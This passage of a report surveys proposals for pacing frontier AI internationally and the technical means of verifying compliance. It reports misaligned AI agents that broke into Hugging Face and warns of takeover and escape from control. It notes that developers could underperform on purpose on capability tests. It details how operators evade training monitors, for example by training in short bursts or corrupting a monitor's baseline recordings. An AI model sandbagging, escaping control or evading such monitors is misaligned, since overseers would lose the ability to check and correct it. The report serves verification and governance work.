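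In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research first, before China agrees to slow down. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used in his model. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, perhaps along the lines of the MIRI draft. If China was determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Making a sacrifice first could persuade a rival that cooperation is safe if the two countries are in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival would use the time to catch up.

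### An atomic agency for AI

Supporters of an international inspectorate usually model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In May 2023 Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's leaders, wrote that the world would probably need something like it for superintelligence. They proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict their use. The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar". In September 2026 a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear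 weapons* (2026).

An international AI agency based on the nuclear model would have a board of governments to set the rules and inspectors to report violations to the Security Council, where the two leading AI powers both have a veto. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency would be better at keeping dangerous systems from spreading to new countries than at restraining those two powers.

An AI counterpart to the nuclear non-proliferation regime would need to offer states something in place of peaceful nuclear technology, such as chips or access to advanced models. But a model can have both civilian and military uses, and a state that has copied it can't be made to give it back.

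OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies first voluntarily adopt some of the proposed international agency's likely requirements, and that individual countries then make them law. The agency would deal only with existential risk and let each country decide matters such as what a chatbot may say. This narrow scope would make it easier for countries to join, but the proposal doesn't explain why a leading power would accept an inspector's order to stop.

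### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. To be certified, a country would have to regulate its own developers to an agreed standard. Members would enforce this through trade by banning imports of goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Applying these bans could be a condition of certification.

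Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards, and the United States checks whether other countries' aviation authorities meet them. In 2021 American officials decided that Mexico's authority did not. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. Mexico improved its inspections to regain full access to a valuable market, without a world government ordering it to.

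The design leaves policing to national governments, which know their own companies, and uses trade bans to give outsiders a reason to join. Such bans made the Montreal Protocol work, but refrigerators containing CFCs were easy to identify. AI may soon play some part in designing, selling or shipping almost everything, so a ban on all goods that involve it would amount to an embargo. Small countries could hardly survive an embargo, and few governments would dare to impose one on China or the United States.

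The organisation would cover only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues exclude military systems because states are much less willing to let outsiders oversee them. Aviation's founding treaty also exempts military aircraft, but those pose little danger to the civil system, whereas a superintelligence built by a defence ministry would be as dangerous as one built by a company. Certification is therefore better suited to restraining careless developers than rival governments that want the most powerful system for themselves.

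### One project for the whole world

Another possible remedy for a race between rival projects is to allow only one project. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. Companies could still build narrow systems.

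A single project would leave only one team in the race model of *Racing to the Precipice*, so nobody would have to cut safety to win. Its system could still fail, which is the other risk in the model. The project might be more careful, but it would have no competitor to notice its mistakes. Whoever controlled it might also in effect govern the world, as Forethought warns.

People often compare a joint international laboratory for superintelligence to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where many governments share machines that none would build alone. But CERN publishes its results, while a superintelligence laboratory would have to keep its most important work secret from the countries that paid for it. Otherwise, each country could use the methods to start its own project.

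Forethought has suggested Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a better model. Votes depended on investment, and the American partner began with about 61%. The United States could accept this because it kept control, and its partners could because they would otherwise have waited years for the service. Later agreements limited any one member to 40% of the votes. China and the Soviet Union stayed outside at first, which mattered little for telephone calls, but if China stayed outside an AI consortium, there would still be a race between two projects.

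The hardest part of MAGIC is the prohibition on everyone outside the consortium. The proposal presents the consortium as a goal and explicitly leaves open whether the prohibition is politically feasible and what laws would enforce it. In practice, the consortium would need most of the measures in the MIRI draft, including the search for hidden chips, before its joint laboratory could begin work.

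### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a design that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a state which sees a rival about to gain complete dominance through AI will sabotage the project before it succeeds. It might start with spying, move on to cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and finally bomb data centres. They argue that this threat deters each side from seeking such dominance. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

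The rules are informal, and each government decides for itself what it will not tolerate. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow more transparency. Governments would also work together to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A country that started a nuclear war could expect to lose its cities, whereas a country whose AI project is sabotaged loses only the project, perhaps temporarily. As an invented example, suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 50 if it succeeded, and that rivals have a 70% chance of discovering it in time and a 70% chance of stopping it once they have. They would stop it 49% of the time, so the project is worth 15.5 on average after costs and the state goes ahead.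 Rivals would have to stop it at least 80% of the time for the threat alone to remove the expected gain. This threshold rises with the value of success, and superintelligence is supposed to be enormously valuable.

Critics have disputed both of those 70% figures. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that states might not be able to see how close a rival was, since an important discovery may leave no trace outside the laboratory. They might miss a real project or attack a harmless one. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that attacking another country's data centres is closer to preventive war than to nuclear deterrence. Such an attack could start the conflict it was meant to avoid, and might fail if the developer had spread its training over many sites.

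Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that AI companies are not hard to spy on, that states can act on imperfect information, and that the alternatives are worse. Their reply has some merit, because a treaty with no threat behind it would depend on trust, and in war games losing sides often attacked the leader even when no treaty required it. But a threat that players carry out so often does not deter very well. It also gives neither side a way to build a superintelligence safely, so it could prolong a dangerous balance for years.

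### The employees' letter

The proposals that got the most attention in 2026 came from people who build AI, and they asked for less than a ban. On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Criminal Law Library Blog, more than a thousand researchers and staff signed it, and they did not ask for a halt. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

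The letter's signatories wanted the American government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* explains that such tools could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. The letter left limits, authority and penalties to be decided later, which probably helped it attract signatures from so many rival companies.

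### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, soon put forward a more specific plan. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he wrote, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned AIs, pursuing goals their developers did not intend, could do. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

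Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in this order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
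3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for an international agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The level just below a pause is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modelled on the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s. The newspaper objects that this would be harder to verify, because satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because nobody could reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Amodei concedes that companies might get round limits on the inputs to AI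 development.

Amodei's plan also asks the United States to slow down while preserving its lead by keeping chips from China. The New Indian Express applies the race model of Roussel and colleagues and finds that the plan fits the case where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and a chip shortage doesn't increase that fear. Export controls could still slow the sprint, which is presumably what Amodei wants. But a government that sees the controls as an attempt to keep it behind has less reason to believe that the talk of safety is sincere.

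Amodei compared evaluators inside the companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, and that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. OpenAI later made the same promise as Anthropic. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators quite the access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Rival governments will be even more reluctant to open their files than these companies are, since the companies are in the same city and chose their evaluators themselves.

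### From promises to law

Amodei accepted much of Karpf's point by the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would make risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators compulsory for frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could block the release, training or even internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. An agency would also set capability thresholds that a company could not cross without matching safety improvements. Amodei preferred these thresholds to a cap on computing power but suggested no figures.

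The most novel part is a waiting period. After training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the next generation for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and the agency could extend the wait. This would give human researchers time to study the model. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four such generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The wait would not limit how much more capable each generation could be. A company might also avoid it by making many small improvements, none big enough to count as "much more capable", unless the agency measured progress over a longer period.

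Anthropic announced voluntary measures at the same time. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began testing a 14-day version of the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei called these measures experiments, so the company can drop them.

He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would want a pause that included everybody, because the answer would show how much of his objection is about China. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary.

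Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead is anything like the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated, the United States could stay ahead through Anthropic's six-week delay without any agreement, but not through one of a year or two. For the longer delay, China would have to slow down as well, or export controls would have to hold it back by much more than they had by 2025.

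### Limits on capability

OpenAI's proposal relies on an agreement between companies. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution in his September essay *An Alien Mind*. On 22 November he went further and proposed that developers commit to common limits and cross them only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should begin (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

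Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Engineers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, average this over a long text and change the sign. The result is the model's loss, *L*, and if they use natural logarithms, as is usual,

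perplexity = *e*ᴸ

A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, or perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know which ones.

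He acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare between companies, because they train on different data, and that it misses improvements made after the first stage of training, such as better step-by-step reasoning, so he would combine it with other tests. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the code is private. Companies normally want to do well on such a test, but a limit would give those close to it a reason to do badly, which they could achieve by leaving out training data that resembles the test.

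On 30 November Altman and Brockman turned the idea into company policy. They proposed raising the limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, starting with people's ability to monitor what a model was doing. Even a system that shared human values might escape human control if it was far beyond human understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its perplexity results over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

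Altman and Brockman based their case on a collective action problem. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, which they said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it could not tell whether its rivals were being equally careful. Common standards would let a company be cautious without falling behind. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal gives governments no specific role and doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In 2023 the two men had wanted an international authority with the power to inspect.

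In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) objects to letting either companies or governments decide how fast frontier AI advances. She would give that decision to a citizens' assembly that is independent of both and represents humanity's diversity. Such an assembly might choose a fairer pace than a council of two powers, but it would have to persuade those powers to enforce its choice.

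### The designs compared

| Design | Who decides | What it limits | Who must join | What happens to violators | Main weakness, and the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft ban | A council led by the United States and China | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored chips and some research | Both leaders, then nearly everyone | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Heavy surveillance and little political will; racing is worse, and adoption can come in stages |
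| Agency like the IAEA | A board of governments | Projects above a threshold of capability or computing power | The countries with such projects | Probably a report to the Security Council | Leading powers can refuse or veto; companies and countries can start voluntarily |
| Certification | An international organisation that certifies countries | Civilian AI below an agreed standard of regulation | Enough large markets to make exclusion costly | Loss of trade and possibly of chips | Omits military AI; states would accept civilian oversight sooner |
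| Single joint project | The member states | All advanced AI development outside the project | All countries able to develop it | Left open | Needs a worldwide ban first; its designers offer an aim and leave feasibility aside |
| Threatened sabotage | Each state for itself | A rival's bid for dominance | Nobody, though rivals must be able to spy and attack | Cyberattack, then physical attack | Mistakes could start a war; the alternatives are worse |
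| Amodei's pacing plan | Companies at first, then regulators, with diplomacy alongside | Unsafe models and the speed of self-improvement | American frontier companies, later China | Regulators block training, use or release | China may not slow down; export controls can preserve the lead |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Agreement among developers | Capability beyond what developers can monitor | All frontier developers | Left open | Perplexity is a poor yardstick alone; developers can combine it with other tests |

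## Technical evidence on checking compliance with an AI agreement

Most of these designs would work only if each country could find out what was happening inside the others' data centres. To enforce something like the MIRI draft, inspectors would need to know where the AI chips are, what the chips are doing, and what AI researchers are working on. Engineers have tested a few verification methods on real chips in a laboratory, while others exist only as designs. Governments have long used inspections and informers to police weapons, but not yet to police AI.

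The most dangerous violator of an AI agreement would be a government. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that a government might spend billions of dollars to evade detection. They want checks strong enough to make a forbidden training run take, for example, a hundred times as long.

### How many chips a cheat would need

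Training rarely keeps a chip fully busy. If an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored under the draft, would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. Scher and colleagues estimate a week and two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, and chips that are busy half the time.

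A cheater could shorten the five years by linking many small groups. A hundred groups of 16, linked without loss, would reach 10²⁴ in 18 days. Real links would waste some of the work, but even with a 90% loss the run would take only six months. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to detect it.

The draft's cautious limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is much harder to enforce than a limit of 10²⁶ would be. A violator with a single hidden building would need only about 320 chips, or 40 eight-chip servers, to reach 10²⁴ in 90 days. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take 32,000 chips, and a site of that size is hard to hide.

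### Following chips from the factory

Future chips will be easier to track than existing ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the leading AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, and other parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on the chips, and two or three companies dominate the production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would register each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and sale to a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register of chips' owners and locations in less than a year.

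A register would reveal who buys chips and how many, which companies would rather keep private. Foreign inspectors could limit what they learn by checking only a sample of the sales records. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, might be unable to join a treaty because of its disputed status, but it already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States. China's growing chip industry is a bigger problem, because tracking would fail if Chinese factories could produce uncounted chips.

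Chips already sold are much harder to find. Millions exist, and no government has a full list. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even if there were only 100,000 and the authorities found 99% of them, the remaining thousand could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

To find such chips, police would pose as buyers and watch repair shops, while governments offered owners money or cheap electricity for moving their chips to monitored sites. The draft's appendix would have them look for the largest clusters first:

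| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found all larger clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9½ months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines are early enough for clusters of exactly these sizes, but not for sizes in between. A hidden cluster of 900 chips could finish a forbidden run in 32 days, more than two months before the authorities were due to find it. Only owners who lied would benefit from this gap, because all owners would have to report their clusters from the first day.

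### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can be used to look for data centres without anyone's permission, and they reveal little beyond a data centre's location. A site with more than 10,000 H100 chips usually stands out from above because of its size, electrical substation and heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites of about that size today.

Electricity use alone is a poorer guide, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, as many other industrial sites do, and its owner can hide this demand by generating power off the grid. Intercepting internet traffic also helps little, because the chips in a training run exchange data over an internal network.

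These methods fail for small clusters. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s use about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, the 320 chips in the hidden building would use as much power as 350 homes. The work that new chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so within two years the same computation would need about 40% of the power.

### Inspections

Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site with existing methods. They would compare serial numbers with the register and leave cameras and seals behind, as nuclear inspectors do. They would need to check only a small random sample. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, an inspector who looked for 300 chips picked at random from the register would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

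The draft provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, and foreign officials could meanwhile search vehicles leaving it. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.

The other would then have to rely on its spies or treat the refusal as a sign of guilt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), points out that nuclear inspectors already draw that inference when a country won't cooperate.

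Inspection reveals more sensitive information than the other methods that are ready now. For example, an inspector sent to count chips may learn the layout of an intelligence agency's data centre. The draft therefore gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, but a government would be most likely to hide a project at those sites.

### Records of what the chips did

Inspectors cannot tell from a chip's location whether it is training a new model or running an existing one to answer people's questions, which engineers call inference. Under a method called compute accounting, a data centre's operator would record every job its chips performed. Inspectors would confirm enough of these records to show that the chip time left unchecked was too little for a forbidden training run.

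That standard is very demanding. The operator of a data centre with 10,000 chips would have to account for more than 99% of its chip-hours. The data centre has 88 million chip-hours in a year, and training an illegal model with 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 700,000 of them, or less than 1%.

Inspectors could test the records by repeating some of the jobs on other computers and checking whether the results matched. They would need the operator's code and data, which may be among a government's most valuable secrets. In principle, a computer that both sides trusted could compare the results and report only whether they matched. Nobody has built a data centre that two rival powers both trust, and Scher and Thiergart think building one might take years of joint work.

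A cruder method is available sooner and needs no access to code. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of about 128 and allow only slow connections between groups. This would slow training, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging large updates, but it would barely affect chips that answer questions, which send out little more than text. An update for a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, would take about a minute over a 25-gigabit-per-second link, and developers normally want to exchange thousands of updates. Slow links would also hamper legal work with images and video. Researchers are finding ways to train with fewer exchanges, so the limit might not work for long.

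### Sensors tested on real chips

Most of the experimental evidence concerns sensors that distinguish training from inference without reading anyone's code. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and memory use. Their system was about 98% accurate across nine types of chip, but it caught only 43% of cases with the most effective disguise, where the operator trained a small add-on to a model in brief bursts between ordinary inference jobs. The operator also controls the software that reports the readings, so a government could forge them.

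In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping their own probe around the power cable of an H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded the chip running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity, and identified training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training is recognisable partly because the power dips briefly each time the chip updates the model.

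They then tried to disguise training in four ways, testing each disguise against a detector trained on the other three. The detection rate was at least 99% for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the fourth, the same trick of brief bursts. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, which is substantial but far less than the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart want.

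A detector trained on known ways of disguising forbidden work may miss a new one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore tests a monitor that is built only from recordings of permitted work and raises an alarm whenever the GPU's supply current looks different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference jobs, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in almost nine hours.

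Kimpson also found a serious weakness. The inspector has to make the first recordings on the operator's own chips, and the operator may cheat during them. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training entirely. The monitor still caught undisguised training and gave no false alarms, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem.

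Kimpson's results come from a single chip running a model with 168 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested only one chip. The evidence for whole data centres comes from simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a building's power supply. The meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but monitoring for a full day still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small training experiments, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much computation for the same result.

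*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much computation took place rather than what kind. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy a chip used sets an upper limit on how many operations it performed. Checking compliance with a FLOP threshold requires knowing the amount of computation, which a sensor that only recognises training doesn't measure.

### Devices that exist only as designs

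Inspectors would learn more from devices built into the chips or sealed beside them. One proposal puts a chip and a small secure processor in a tamper-proof box that destroys the chip if anybody opens it. The processor could record what the chip does or limit which other chips it communicates with. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure devices inside the chips themselves and still expected those devices to take two to five years.

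The same hardware could also check a chip's location. The chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would reveal only its general location, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply within a thousandth of a second would put the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret digital key could make another machine answer in its place.

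*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would copy all traffic between a cluster and the outside world for later checking. The design is schematic, and nobody has built the device. Each side will suspect the other of hiding a back door in any such equipment, which is reasonable when an American company designs most of the chips.

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that a determined state could get around the first three until much more research is done.

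The benefit of several layers depends on whether they fail independently. If each of the six layers independently missed half of all violations, together they would miss fewer than 2%. But a government that ran its secret project on chips nobody had found could avoid the taps, the sensors and any feature that inspectors had to install. If only the three layers that rely on people remained, together they would miss 12.5%.

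### Interviews and whistleblowers

A secret project needs researchers, electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Governments could offer informers money and asylum for themselves and their families, and could question people whose work brings them close to forbidden research. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to ready because they need no new technology, but say that nobody knows how effective they would be.

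The Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely secret until Pasechnik defected. If each participant had an independent 1% chance of informing in a given year, a project with only 100 people would have a 63% chance of exposure that year. But people in such projects do not decide independently whether to inform, because they share loyalties and the same fear of punishment, and governments choose them for their discretion.

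There may be no good substitute for informers in monitoring research, because a better training method can start as an idea and a few small experiments, well below any threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could track that many people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and a new approach might come from any of them.

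The draft would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, possibly with the researchers' own government present to prevent misconduct. Their government's presence would protect honest researchers from harassment, but it would make someone in a secret state project much less likely to tell the truth.

### Better algorithms and automated research

The strongest technical objection to a fixed threshold is that it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then in two years 16 chips could train in under seven months a model that would take them five years today. To restore the five years, the authorities would have to lower the unmonitored limit from 16 chips to fewer than two and find all the small clusters that the new limit made illegal.

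Scher and Thiergart mention that better algorithms are also available to whoever has the most chips, so the largest projects may keep the most capable models. If an agreement only has to stop anyone from overtaking the leaders, inspectors can concentrate on large sites. That doesn't help if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, because small clusters will eventually reach it. The draft relies on its ban on research to delay that, so the limit on chips, though easier to check, depends on the part of the agreement that is hardest to check.

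Policing how people use a finished model is also harder than detecting the training of a new one. The probe experiments can show that a chip is running a model, but not whether the model is writing software for a bank or designing its own successor. Amodei's waiting period would forbid designing a successor but allow much of the software writing, so inspectors would need to see the work itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the most capable models in a few very secure data centres and monitoring those closely. Securing a model against the best state hackers could take years, and if someone copied it elsewhere, inspectors would not be monitoring that copy.

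## What governments have agreed on AI so far

No rival governments have yet agreed to let each other check their AI work in any of these ways. Since 2023, governments have produced one treaty, several nonbinding declarations, a UN panel of scientists, and a promise by the United States and China to talk and to warn each other about accidents. Public statements like these are good evidence of what a government will or won't promise, but much weaker evidence of what it does afterwards, since it can sign a declaration and change nothing, or take precautions it never announces.

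### Binding law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024 that countries outside the Council can also join. Countries that ratify the treaty must ensure that their public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but they can choose how. These countries review one another's progress at a conference, but the treaty does not provide for inspectors or fines.

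The treaty does little about the dangers of frontier AI. It leaves out national defence, lets countries exempt national security activities, and mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet in use. Two defence ministries could race to build a superintelligence without breaking the treaty. The United States signed it under President Biden, but a signature alone does not oblige a country to carry it out. China took no part in the negotiations.

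The European Union's AI Act has more force, because regulators can fine a foreign company that offers its models in Europe. But their power, like that of Australia's planned regulator, covers only their own market.

There is no treaty on AI weapons. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, under rules that let any single country block an agreement. They extended the talks to 2028 shortly before the Bridgetown summit of November 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

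### Declarations, and who refused to sign them

Britain held the first summit on AI safety in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where its codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, on purpose or by accident. They promised to study the problem together. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and in November 2026 France launched a separate appeal, the Paris Call. The three governments whose signatures have attracted most attention were not consistent:

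| Declaration | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 (first signatories) | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

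Companies made the most specific promises of the summit series. At Seoul, 16 developers, one of them Chinese, promised to publish how they would measure severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they had set themselves, but no government agreed to check that they complied.

About 100 countries took part in the Paris summit of February 2025, according to MLex, and 58 of them signed its statement. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) summarizes the statement as calling for AI to be open, inclusive and ethical. In the text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, the signatories only "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) reported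 that Andrea Miotti, one of the three people who proposed the MAGIC consortium, complained that the draft did not mention the security risks of superintelligence.

The British government refused to sign for a similar reason. A spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions about national security (quoted in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*). The US government gave no reason at the time, although Vice President JD Vance used his speech at the summit to warn against too much regulation. Britain stayed out because the text asked for too little, and the United States probably because it disliked the whole idea. Counting signatures hides this difference. It also makes China's signature look like cooperation, when it may only show that the vague text committed China to nothing.

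A year later in New Delhi, all three signed the declaration, along with dozens of others. But it relied on voluntary measures, much as one would expect from Barrett's work on treaties.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty people, in person and by video, to discuss AI security. They included heads of government, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting ended with the Paris Call, which is more detailed than the summit declarations. Companies signed it alongside governments.

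ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes promises by AI developers and governments. Developers would report the known risks of their systems, let qualified outsiders test them, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and settle who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. Both groups would work on a common evaluation method, publish non-sensitive results in one place, and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. If Australia and the United States had both kept such promises in June, Australia might have heard about the Medicare breach much sooner and would have had a clearer idea of whom to hold responsible.

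The first six countries to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society organisations. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but were not among the first signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

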